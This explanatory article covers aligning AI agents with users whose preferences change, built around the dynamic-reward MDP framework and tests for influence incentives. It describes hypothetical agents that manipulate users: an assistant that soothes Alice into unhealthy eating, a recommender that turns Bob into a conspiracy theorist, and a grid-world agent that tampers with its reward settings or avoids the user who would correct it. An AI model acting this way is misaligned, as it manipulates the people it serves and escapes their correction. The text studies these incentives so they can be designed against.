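# Aligning AI agents with users whose preferences change

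## Why changing preferences are a problem for alignment

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human preferences, values or intentions. Much of it concerns agents, which are systems that take a series of actions on someone's behalf, such as an assistant that orders food and answers messages or a recommender system that picks the next video. Developers commonly specify an agent's aim with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation to represent how a person evaluates it. They then train the agent towards behaviour with a high total score.

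This works well when the scoring rule is fixed, as it is in chess, but people's preferences change. People take up diets and drop them, and a system that talks with someone every day can change what they want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's preferences, or which combination of them, an AI system should optimise when those preferences change over time.

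### The ordinary set-up

The standard mathematical description of an agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has four parts. For a food-ordering assistant, the states $S$ are the situations it can face, including details such as the time of day and what the user ate yesterday. The actions $A$ are to order a salad, order a burger, suggest a walk, or do nothing. The transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each such step. "Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the present one and the action, so the state must include any part of the past that matters.

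A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. The optimisation horizon, $H$, is the number of future steps whose rewards the agent takes into account. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ averages over the possible courses of events under the policy, since transitions involve chance. The horizon alone can determine which action is best. Suppose one action gives a reward of 5 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another gives 1 immediately and 10 at the next step. The first action is better with a horizon of one step (5 versus 1), but the second is better with a horizon of two (11 versus 5).

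In this model, situations change from step to step, partly because of the agent's own actions, but $R$ stays fixed. It does not depend on the date or on the state of mind of the person whose evaluation it is supposed to represent. This is harmless in a board game, but with a human user it is a substantial assumption, and one that is easy to overlook because the formula does not make it explicit.

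### Where the reward function comes from

For most everyday tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or suggesting a good dinner, nobody can write $R$ down by hand. Reward learning is the attempt to estimate $R$ from evidence about people, such as their demonstrations, ratings, choices or clicks. Developers usually first fit a reward model to the evidence, then train the agent to maximise the model's score. In recommender systems the first phase is almost trivial, because designers equate reward with clicks or another measure of engagement. Either way, the first phase produces a single function, and the second phase uses it to score every step.

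The best-known version for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a system of three parts: collect human preferences, train a reward model on them, and optimise the policy against the reward model, with a penalty that stops it from drifting too far from the model it started as. The preferences are comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula that links these choices to scores:

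$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the reward model, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The predicted chance that a person prefers $y_1$ is 50% if the reward model scores both responses equally, and about 88% if it scores $y_1$ higher by 2.

Both reward learning in its usual form and RLHF thus assume one fixed reward function. In the formula, $r$ depends only on the prompt and the response. The model allows for inconsistent answers, but only as random errors around fixed scores. If a person chooses salad over a burger in every comparison in March and the burger over salad in every comparison in June, and equal numbers of both are pooled, the best-fitting model gives the two meals the same score. It then predicts a 50% chance of choosing salad in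 each month, which is wrong for both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, stresses that human feedback is noisy, subjective and heterogeneous. A change of mind differs from noise because it shifts choices in a particular direction.

Personalisation is at best a partial remedy. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) distinguishes methods that adopt one set of values as a static target from methods that aim at whatever preferences the assistant currently infers for its user, and finds that both assume stationarity. A personalised assistant keeps its target up to date, but its developers have given it no account of how the user came to have those preferences, or of its own part in shaping them.

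### Alice and her assistant

Carroll and colleagues introduce the difficulty through the example of Alice, a user with health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and tells it to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food.

It is hard to say what the assistant should do. Refusing would honour an instruction that Alice presumably gave because she expected a moment like this one, but complying would respect her autonomy as an adult who is now asking for her dinner. An ordinary reward function cannot resolve this, because whoever writes it must first decide whether it represents Alice's earlier preferences or her current ones.

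In the next part of the example, developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to higher satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, ignores her original wish and supports a routine of unhealthy eating. Alice ends up satisfied, and by stipulation her satisfaction is real. But Alice as she was at the start might be horrified by the outcome and regard the assistant's influence as manipulation.

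Suppose encouragement gives Alice a satisfaction of 4 a week, because she values the help but dislikes the nagging. Over ten weeks, that totals 40. Suppose reassurance gives her only 2 in the first week, while she still worries, and 9 in each of the other nine, when she has stopped. That totals 83, so training on total satisfaction favours reassurance, even if the assistant has no intention of misleading anyone. But if Alice judged the same ten weeks of reassurance and fast food by her first-week preferences, she might score each week −5, for a total of −50.

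The example contains two separate problems. The first is how to decide between Alice's earlier instruction and her later request. This problem would remain even if the assistant had no influence on Alice and a friend had talked her out of the diet. It resembles the problem of combining different people's preferences, which social choice theory studies, except that here the preferences belong to Alice at different times.

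People's judgments can also shift without a real change of mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people whose moral judgments shifted over repeated sessions. Some of them relied on fewer features of the cases as the sessions went on, which could be because tired people attend only to what seems most important. A developer might reasonably want to align an AI system with the judgments these people made when they weighed everything. Alice's request for fast food could likewise come from a considered change of view or from a long day at work, and she may word it the same way in both cases.

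The other problem is that the agent can change the preferences it is judged by. Deciding in favour of the later Alice makes this problem worse, because the assistant can then earn its reward by making her easy to please. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2024 paper, had argued in a 2019 book that a system optimised in a straightforward way to satisfy future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a standard based only on whether a system satisfies expressed preferences cannot distinguish systems that respect human agency from systems that win compliance by shaping what people come to want. In the invented sums, the figure is 83 whether Alice came to accept her habits after reflection or the assistant wore down her worries.

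Siding with the earlier Alice has drawbacks too. People often have good reasons for giving up an old preference. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* also warns that assistants that hold users to their past preferences could, if widely used, slow change in a whole society's values.

Changing preferences are a problem even for systems that developers build solely for the user's welfare, which are the systems Carroll and colleagues concentrate on. Commercial pressure often runs against the user's interests, which adds to the problem.

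### Why a ban on influence is no easy way out

Forbidding agents to affect what people want would defeat the purpose of some systems. A good tutor may get a student to care about a subject that used to bore them. People use therapy chatbots because they want to think and feel differently. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have such systems. Similarly, Alice asked for help to be healthier. Steady encouragement to eat well is influence just as much as reassurance is, so a strict ban would rule out the help she requested along with the harm she did not foresee.

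Most systems also probably could not obey the ban. A social media feed has to show something, and whatever it shows may nudge the reader towards some hobby, travel destination or political party. Designers can leave preference change out of their model, but it can still happen. Carroll and colleagues compare the omission to "fairness through unawareness", the hope that a classifier will treat groups fairly if its makers delete the column that records group membership. The user's reactions are still part of the environment in which the agent learns, and if shifting them raises the reward, the agent can learn to do so. Designers therefore want an agent that influences people only in acceptable ways, but people disagree about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

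### The economists' dispute over fixed tastes

Economists faced this problem long before AI assistants existed, and for decades most of them left changing tastes out of their models. Stigler and Becker (1977) gave the classic defence of this practice in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains: arguing about either is pointless, because neither changes from one year to the next or differs between people. Their argument is mainly about method. An economist who explains new behaviour by a new taste stops looking for causes, while one who holds tastes fixed must keep looking for a change in prices or incomes. If a man listens to more good music every year, his taste may be constant; practice has made him better at appreciating music, so each unit of appreciation takes him less time. They claimed that "no significant behavior has been illuminated by assumptions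 of differences in tastes". Harsanyi (1953), in *Welfare economics of variable tastes*, had already asked how to judge a person's welfare when tastes vary. By Carroll and colleagues' account, he relied on what people say they prefer and had to assume that one can compare a person's utility before and after the change. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied someone who makes the best available plan and later abandons it, although nothing unexpected has happened. The person weights a pleasure by how far off it is, so the weights shift as the date approaches, and unless the discount rate is constant, the old plan stops looking best. Carroll and colleagues read Strotz as keeping the underlying preferences fixed and attributing the inconsistency to discounting. That reading fits his equations, but perhaps fits his last section less well, where he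 calls the individual over time "an infinity of individuals" and concludes that consumer sovereignty has no meaning in such a case.

The argument for fixed tastes does not carry over well to the design of agents. Stigler and Becker defended fixed tastes as an assumption for explaining behaviour, and wanted it judged by its results. A designer has to choose what an agent should aim for, and correctly predicting that Alice will buy a burger does not settle that choice. Even if we say, as Stigler and Becker might, that Alice always had the same taste for peace of mind and reassurance only made it easier to get, the Alice of the first week would object to the outcome just as much.

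Strotz comes closer to the problem. One of his strategies for the inconsistent planner is precommitment, or closing off future options in advance. His epigraph comes from the *Odyssey*, where Ulysses orders his crew to tighten his bonds if he begs for release. Alice's first instruction is a similar order, with the assistant as her crew. But obeying it assumes that the earlier self has the authority to bind the later one, and Strotz was cautious about granting that authority. He would let people commit their future spending if the commitment began a couple of years ahead, but he worried about decisions that bring immediate pleasure and later harm. In 2005, half a century later, von Weizsäcker was still asking how anyone can evaluate an economic system with a measuring rod that changes with the system.

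An AI agent can learn to change the preferences it is evaluated against. To address this, a designer first needs a model in which the user's reward function can change and the agent's actions can affect that change. The dynamic-reward Markov decision process (MDP) of Carroll and colleagues includes both features, which the ordinary MDP lacks. With such a model, the designer can test a proposed objective by asking whether an agent that pursued it perfectly would have reason to influence the user. The designer must then choose an objective, which means deciding which reward function scores each step and how many steps ahead to count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidates and find that each either leaves room for undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the agent's best option is to do nothing. Finally, the designer must check the trained system, because training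 may in effect reward a different objective from the one its developers intended.

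## Modelling a user whose preferences can change

The dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, is an ordinary MDP with the user's state of mind added. Carroll and colleagues define it by five components:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

The situations $S$ and the actions $A$ are as before. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the user can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes everything about the user at a given time that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function, now $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$, gives the joint probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state. It therefore covers both the changes of mind that would have happened anyway and those the agent causes. A separate reward function $R_\theta$ for each cognitive state replaces the single $R$.

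Each of these functions scores every possible step, including steps the user would experience in a different cognitive state. On the day she starts her diet, Alice can score her assistant's decision to order her a burger ten weeks later, when she no longer cares about the diet. The later Alice may give the same order a high score. A DR-MDP includes both scores, while an ordinary MDP includes only one because it is equivalent to a DR-MDP with a single cognitive state.

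Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows all the reward functions and how the user moves between cognitive states. In practice the designer would have to learn these, and they sketch a way to do so by pooling feedback from many people in many cognitive states. This works only if any two people in the same cognitive state evaluate everything alike and change in the same way, which is a strong assumption. Assuming perfect knowledge strengthens their negative results, however, because the difficulties they find would remain even for a designer who knew everything about the user. They also restrict $\Theta$ to reachable cognitive states, those that could occur under at least one policy. This excludes the preferences of a perfectly informed and impartial Alice, because no policy could produce her.

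A more awkward limitation is that the reward functions score situations and actions, but not changes from one cognitive state to another. A user who objects to being changed can express this only by giving low scores to the actions that would cause the change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest extending the model so that users can evaluate the changes directly. They also suggest letting $\theta$ stand for the combined preferences of a group. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* builds on their work to study whole populations, and reports dynamics that models of individuals do not easily predict.

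### Bob and the conspiracy theories

A small example from Carroll and colleagues has one situation, two actions and two cognitive states. An AI system can either show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts in his natural state. Showing him conspiracy theories puts him in the influenced state, in which he is a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing returns him to the natural state, or leaves him there. The two versions of Bob score the actions like this:

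| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and his −100 applies even to times when he would have become a believer. Influenced Bob wants to see them, and would want the system to keep showing them even if he stopped believing.

We can work out what one version of Bob would want overall by fixing his cognitive state $\theta$ and using its reward function at every step, whatever state Bob is actually in. A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it maximises the expected sum of rewards, as in an ordinary MDP, with $R_\theta$ in place of $R$. The subscript is $\theta$ rather than $\theta_t$ because the reward function stays fixed when Bob changes. Over three steps, natural Bob gives 30 to a policy of always doing nothing and −300 to a policy of always showing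 conspiracy theories. Influenced Bob gives them −300 and 300. Under either reward function, each step's reward depends only on the action, so the best policy takes the higher-scoring action every time. It never shows conspiracy theories if we use natural Bob's reward function and always shows them if we use influenced Bob's.

No policy is best for both natural Bob and influenced Bob. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every $\theta$ in $\Theta$. Disagreement about the value of actions is not enough to create this ambiguity. If influenced Bob scored doing nothing at 60 and conspiracy theories at 50, he would disagree with natural Bob about the value of each action, but both would still want the system to do nothing, so the designer would have an obvious policy to choose.

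The test for ambiguity works even if the two versions of Bob use different scales. Multiplying natural Bob's scores by ten doesn't change his best policy, and the test never adds his scores to influenced Bob's. This is useful because it is far from clear that a score of 100 from one version of a person means as much as 100 from another.

### Scoring a whole interaction

An ordinary MDP comes with a definition of success. In a normatively ambiguous DR-MDP, the designer has to supply one. Carroll and colleagues express it as a utility function $U(\xi)$, where $\xi$ is a trajectory, the full record of an interaction:

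$$\xi = (s_0, \theta_0, a_0,\; s_1, \theta_1, a_1,\; \ldots,\; s_H, \theta_H)$$

A policy is optimal with respect to $U$ if it maximises the expected value of $U(\xi)$. Choosing $U$ amounts to choosing a notion of alignment, because it settles whose evaluations count at each step and therefore, indirectly, which influence on the user is worth having. Here are three possible choices for Bob, again over three steps:

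| Choice of $U$ | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob scores every step | 30 | −300 |
| Influenced Bob scores every step | −300 | 300 |
| Bob scores each step as he is when it begins | 30 | 100 |

In the bottom row, Bob is still in his natural state when the system first shows him a conspiracy theory, so that step scores −100. The other two steps score 100 each. This way of scoring is called real-time reward, one of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

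Real-time reward adds up scores from different versions of Bob, so here the scale of each version's scores matters. If natural Bob's scores are multiplied by ten, doing nothing earns 100 a step. Showing conspiracy theories loses 1,000 at the first step and then also earns 100 a step, so its total stays lower however long the interaction lasts. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist therefore no longer maximises real-time reward, although both versions of Bob have the same preferences as before.

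Carroll and colleagues defend the original scores only as what each version of Bob might plausibly report if asked. One objection is that natural Bob, if he is really so appalled, should have given a score low enough to outweigh all of influenced Bob's later enjoyment. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. If natural Bob may adjust his scores to get his way, influenced Bob may raise his own in response, and the two would keep adjusting their scores forever.

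### What a reward function stands for

That defence fits their practical definition of a reward function. $R_\theta$ is whatever the best available reward-learning method would output when applied to the person in cognitive state $\theta$ to learn how they would currently evaluate any step. It need not measure pleasure or welfare. On this definition, it is hard to deny that reward functions change, since, as Carroll and colleagues point out, one need only imagine applying the same method to the same person 80 years apart.

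Reward learning does not separate people's preferences from everything else that affects their feedback. A method that learns from clicks may conclude that people prefer clickbait, and one that learns from a weak chess player's games may conclude that the player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues therefore refer to cognitive states rather than just preferences. By their definition, however, eating breakfast can change someone's reward function. A person who has just eaten gives a low score to an assistant that serves breakfast again, though few people would say that the person's preferences have changed.

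Carroll and colleagues agree that hunger, passing urges and changed beliefs should generally not count as changes of reward, but their model does not ensure this. If a designer can separate one of these factors from the rest, it can go into the situation $s$; otherwise it stays in $\theta$. Hunger is fairly easy to separate. If the situation includes the time of the last meal, one fixed reward function can score breakfast highly before the user has eaten and poorly just afterwards.

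Beliefs are harder to handle. Perhaps Bob has always wanted to be well informed and now believes the conspiracy theories are true, in which case only his beliefs have changed. A designer who treats Bob's beliefs as part of the situation still has to prevent the agent from scoring well by deceiving him. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring every step as the user would if their beliefs were correct. That is a choice of $U$, and someone also has to decide which beliefs are correct, a decision that Bob would dispute once he had been influenced.

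People who are still finding out what they want pose a similar difficulty. *Moral Change or Noise?* points to methods that model how a person learns their own preferences by making decisions and aim at the well-formed preferences the person eventually reaches. A developer can use such a method only after establishing that the person's answers are changing because of learning and not, say, fatigue.

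### Putting the cognitive state into the situation

Readers who know MDPs may object that changing preferences don't require a new model. The designer could add the user's state of mind, $\theta$, to the state, giving $\dot{s} = (s, \theta)$, and use a single fixed reward function, $R(\dot{s}_t, a_t, \dot{s}_{t+1})$. The user's state of mind would then be another changeable feature of the environment, like the weather.

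The notation is sound, but the designer still has to specify the reward function. When the system shows natural Bob a conspiracy theory, he is natural before the step and influenced after it, and the two versions of him disagree about the step's value by 200 points. Evaluating the step with $\theta_t$, Bob's state at the start, means choosing real-time reward. A designer who does this because it seems the obvious convention has made a contestable decision without noticing. The expanded state gives no reason to prefer $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, or to a version of Bob who is present at neither time. If the designer leaves the function undecided, the expansion has solved nothing, because choosing the function is the original problem. Carroll and colleagues add that the notation $R_\theta$ at least makes the options easy to write down, including what natural Bob thinks of a future in which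 he is happily manipulated.

Making the reward function part of the environment still leaves much open, as an earlier model shows. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that can alter their own reward functions. In its example, an agent in a small grid world pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1.

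The agent's behaviour depends on how it uses these settings. A standard agent is rewarded at each step according to the settings at that step, so it switches the two settings to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. A second agent judges its whole plan by its current settings and accounts for how new settings would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. A third also judges its plan by its current settings but ignores that effect. It has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds, as intended. All three face the same grid, so a full description of the environment does not determine what the agent should optimise. Everitt and colleagues could say which agent behaved correctly because they had stipulated that the user wanted diamonds all along. Bob's case is harder because it lacks such a stipulation.

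### Rewriting any objective as an ordinary MDP

The objection is right about one thing: a designer who has chosen $U$ can always go back to an ordinary MDP. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any DR-MDP and any $U$, there is an ordinary MDP with exactly the same optimal policies. They construct it by putting the entire history into the state:

$$\dot{s}_t = (s_0, \theta_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, \theta_t)$$

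Transitions follow the same probabilities as before, and each one adds the latest action, situation and cognitive state to the record. The reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the utility of the completed trajectory:

$$\dot{R}(\dot{s}_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} U(\xi) & \text{if } t = H-1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rewards along any trajectory then add up to $U(\xi)$, so a policy that is best in one model is best in the other. The construction includes the history because rewards in an MDP can depend only on the current step, while $U$ can depend on anything that has happened. Some objectives don't need the full history, such as real-time reward, which needs only the current cognitive state. But the general construction soon becomes unwieldy. Even with only two actions, Bob's system has more than a million possible histories after 20 steps.

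*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example of why the state may have to include the past. An agent values a day of play at 0.5 and a day of work at 0.3. The value of play halves with each day of delay, while the value of work falls by only a tenth. Working every day from now on is worth 3.00 in total. Playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20, and playing for two days first is worth 3.18. The best plan is to play for one day and then work. But the next day the agent faces the same choice with no record of having played, so it plays again, and it continues this way forever, which is worth only 1.00. Pitis proves that, under standard conditions of rational choice, no reward function without memory can combine objectives that discount the future at different rates. The proposed remedy expands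 the state and adds one parameter per objective.

Under either result, the designer still has to choose what to aim for. In Bob's three steps, a system that always shows conspiracy theories ends with a reward of −300 if the designer chose natural Bob's evaluations and 300 if the designer chose influenced Bob's. The construction works equally well for both choices, with the same states, actions and transitions. The designer can't decide from the numbers alone, because the same numbers could describe an AI trainer that nudges a tired user to exercise, which many people would welcome. In Pitis's setting, the designer may have to choose, for instance, between fairness to several generations of users and plans that are consistent over time.

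### Whether each person has one true reward function

The theorem does not rule out a more philosophical objection. If one function over histories can represent any $U$, perhaps one such function is the right one for Bob. It would express what he really wants, all things considered, and the scores he gives in his two cognitive states would be distorted readings of it. The designer would then only need to measure that function rather than choose one.

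Carroll and colleagues see two ways to obtain such a function. Either the reward-learning method would have to correct the distortions in people's feedback, or people would have to give undistorted feedback.

Correcting the feedback requires a model of how people's behaviour departs from what they want. RLHF allows for random errors, but many of the departures are systematic. These biases cannot be learned from data on behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer who knows only how the person would act in every situation cannot infer the reward function, because every reward function can be paired with some planner that produces the same behaviour. Say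 Bob always clicks on conspiracy theories. He may want to see them and be good at getting what he wants, want to avoid them and be perfectly bad at it, or be indifferent and click regardless. All three explanations predict the same clicks, so watching Bob for longer will not help. An agent that knows only Bob's behaviour also has no safe policy. Whatever policy it follows, under some possible reward function it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

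Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we cannot find the right explanation by choosing the simplest one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation, and by that measure degenerate explanations like the ones above are among the simplest. A sensible explanation is also about as complex as another one with the opposite reward function. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but only by already knowing which explanation that is.

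They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about people's wants or errors that observation alone cannot supply. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) investigates which assumptions might make it possible to learn biases from data. Carroll and colleagues think this looks challenging even under the favourable assumptions it considers. It would also be hard to know whether such a method had succeeded. *Human irrationality* (2021) explains that nobody has direct access to a real person's reward function, so researchers could check an inferred one only against another inference, which might share its mistakes. That work instead uses simulated people whose reward functions and irrationalities the researchers set themselves.

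Undistorted feedback is no easier to get. Philosophers have described the ideal judge as fully informed, impartial and calm, and according to Carroll and colleagues, Firth (1952) even required the judge to be omniscient. A designer cannot make Bob meet these conditions before asking him about his video feed.

There may also be no single underlying function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. *Constructive Alignment* describes preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, which makes a single function seem less likely. Carroll and colleagues do not rule one out, but they doubt that it exists and expect it to remain inaccessible if it does.

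We can still know something about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people judge one another to be irrational and often agree in these judgments, so they must share some normative assumptions. For example, hardly anyone would conclude that the weak chess player wants to lose. People are much less likely to agree in a case like Alice's, where one observer sees a lapse of willpower and another sees an adult who has changed her mind. A designer who calls one of Alice's reward functions the true one takes a side in that dispute, and has thereby chosen a $U$.

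## Testing whether an objective rewards influence

Whether an agent has influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. A person may listen to more jazz every year because of an app's recommendations, or might have done so without them. Carroll and colleagues therefore measure influence against a baseline, the inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the agent does nothing at every step.

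### The procedure

Their definitions give a designer a way to check any proposed objective in a given DR-MDP:

1. Fix the inaction policy by deciding which action counts as doing nothing.
2. Work out the natural reward evolution, which is how the user's reward function would change under the inaction policy. Formally, it is the probability distribution $\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$ over sequences of cognitive states $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1})$.
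3. Find the policies that are optimal for the objective.
4. Compare the distribution under each optimal policy with the natural one.

A policy influences the reward if its distribution differs from the natural one. The objective has an influence incentive in that setting if this holds for every optimal policy $\pi^*$:

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi^*) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U(\xi)]$$

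The condition is strict because it must hold for every optimal policy. An objective that passes the test has at least one optimal policy without influence, but training may not find that policy. For example, an objective that gives all trajectories the same score has no influence incentive, because inaction is as good as anything else. Training on it could still produce an agent that influences people a great deal.

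The condition is very easy to meet in another respect, because any difference between the distributions counts, however small and whether or not the user would welcome it. Preventing a change also counts. If Alice would have lost interest in her diet by June and her assistant keeps her committed to it, the assistant has influenced her, even though her preferences stay the same.

Carroll and colleagues also give a rough working definition of influence in a particular direction. There is an incentive for influence towards a cognitive state $\theta$ if $\theta$ is the most likely final state under any optimal policy but not under inaction. Influence need not have a direction in this sense. If an agent raises the chance that Bob ends up a conspiracy theorist from 10% to 40%, it has influenced him, but his natural state is still the most likely outcome.

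In some settings, the agent cannot influence the user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues call the reward uninfluenceable if all policies produce the natural reward evolution. The user's preferences may still change. For example, someone's appetite for soup may vary with the weather, regardless of what their lunch-ordering agent does.

The definition has a small gap because the sequence $\xi^\theta$ stops at $\theta_{H-1}$, which leaves out any change that the agent's last action causes. Carroll and colleagues remark that if Bob's evaluations at the end count, manipulating him is optimal even in a one-step interaction. But the sequence then contains only Bob's starting state, which is the same under every policy, so the test detects no influence. Adding $\theta_H$ to the sequence would close the gap.

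### A worked case

We apply the numbers from one of Carroll and colleagues' abstract examples to an imagined music app. The app can either play a listener's usual music, which we treat as doing nothing, or promote a genre that the listener dislikes. Its first choice commits it for the whole interaction. The usual music scores 1 at every step. Promotion scores −10 at each of the first two steps. Then the listener's taste changes, and the promoted genre scores 9, 8, 7 and 6 over the next four steps as the novelty wears off.

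In a six-step interaction, the listener keeps the old taste throughout under inaction, so that is the natural reward evolution. Under promotion, the listener has the old taste for two steps and the new one for four. Real-time reward scores each step by the listener's taste at that step, so promotion totals 10 and the usual music totals 6. The only optimal policy is to promote, which makes the listener's taste depart from the natural reward evolution. Real-time reward therefore has an influence incentive towards the new taste in this example.

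If the objective instead scores all six steps by the listener's original taste, promotion totals −60 and the usual music still totals 6. The optimal policy is then inaction, so there is no influence incentive.

### Whether the agent gains from the change

An older line of research uses causal models to test whether an agent gains by controlling some variable, such as the user's preferences. An agent that does has what *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls an instrumental control incentive. To find one, researchers draw the decision problem as a causal influence diagram, with squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, circles for everything else and arrows for causal influence.

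An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if it can affect the variable and would gain from doing so. *Incentives from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who would like to control the weather but has no such incentive because none of his decisions affect it. Earlier definitions did not require that the agent be able to affect the variable. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) object that under one of these definitions, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

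Carey and colleagues give the formal condition, under the shorter name "control incentive", for problems with a single decision. There is an incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, the agent can find itself in some situation where an alternative decision $d$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D]$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is what the agent observes before deciding, and $U$ is its total reward. $U_{X_d}$ is the total reward the agent would get if $X$ took the value it would have had under decision $d$, while the agent's actual decision had its other effects.

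The music app makes only one real decision, so the condition applies to it directly. Under real-time reward, the optimal policy is to promote the new genre, for a total of 10. Let $X$ be the listener's taste over the six steps, and let $d$ be playing the usual music. If the app promoted the new genre but the listener's taste stayed as $d$ would have left it, every step would score −10, for a total of −60. The totals differ, so the app has an instrumental control incentive on the listener's taste. If the objective instead scores every step by the original taste, replacing one course of taste with another leaves the total at 6, so there is no such incentive. Both tests give the same results so far.

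The causal approach is practical because a designer can often apply it without any numbers. An instrumental control incentive on $X$ is possible only if the causal diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through $X$ to the reward. Everitt and colleagues stress that such a path shows only that the reward can depend on $X$, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists.

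*Agent Incentives* applies this to a recommender system. The posts the system shows affect the user's opinions, and those opinions affect the clicks that earn it reward, so there is a path from the posts to the reward through the user's opinions. The paper proposes basing the reward instead on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The system still benefits from choosing posts the user would have clicked on with those opinions, but changing the user's opinions no longer increases its reward.

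### Influence as a side effect

The two tests give different results when influence earns the agent no reward. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an agent rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. If it ran the music app, its optimal policy would be to toss a fair coin to choose between the usual music and promotion. Half the time the listener's taste would change, which never happens under inaction, so the objective has an influence incentive by Carroll and colleagues' definition. But the listener's taste wouldn't affect the agent's reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on that taste.

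Nobody is likely to build that agent, but the redesigned recommender raises the same issue. Suppose the user's original opinions make them likely to click on political quarrels. The policy that maximizes predicted clicks may then show them quarrels every evening, and after a month they may be much more partisan. This change does not raise predicted clicks, so the recommender passes the causal test. But it fails the comparison with inaction, at least if the user would have stayed less partisan without it.

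One reason to worry more about influence that raises the agent's reward is that better training will tend to find more effective ways of changing the user. Training puts no such pressure on side effects. Designers can also use the causal test to locate the source of the problem and see which path to cut. But Carroll and colleagues point out that designs of this kind assume side effects are usually less harmful than influence the agent gains from, and they doubt that this holds in many real domains. They therefore prefer the more conservative definition.

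Another reason to prefer the comparison with inaction is that it covers influence after training, whereas researchers have usually looked for incentives in the causal structure of the training set-up. A system that learns from old click logs cannot change anyone while it trains, because the people in the logs have already clicked, but its policy can still change people once it is in use. It hardly matters to the partisan user whether that change increased the recommender's reward.

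Taken literally, Carroll and colleagues' definition does not cover everything that the causal definition covers, although they describe theirs as the broader one. In a three-step version of the music example, the usual music totals 3 under real-time reward and promotion totals −11, so the optimal policy is inaction and there is no influence incentive. But if the app played the usual music while the listener's taste changed as it would have under promotion, the total would fall from 3 to −8, because the new taste gives the usual music −10. The app therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the listener's taste, because it gains from the taste staying as it is. That could matter later, for instance if a friend were about to win the listener over to the new genre and the app could interfere.

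Neither test measures how strong an incentive is, so each gives the same result whether the agent gains 0.01 or 70 from changing the user.

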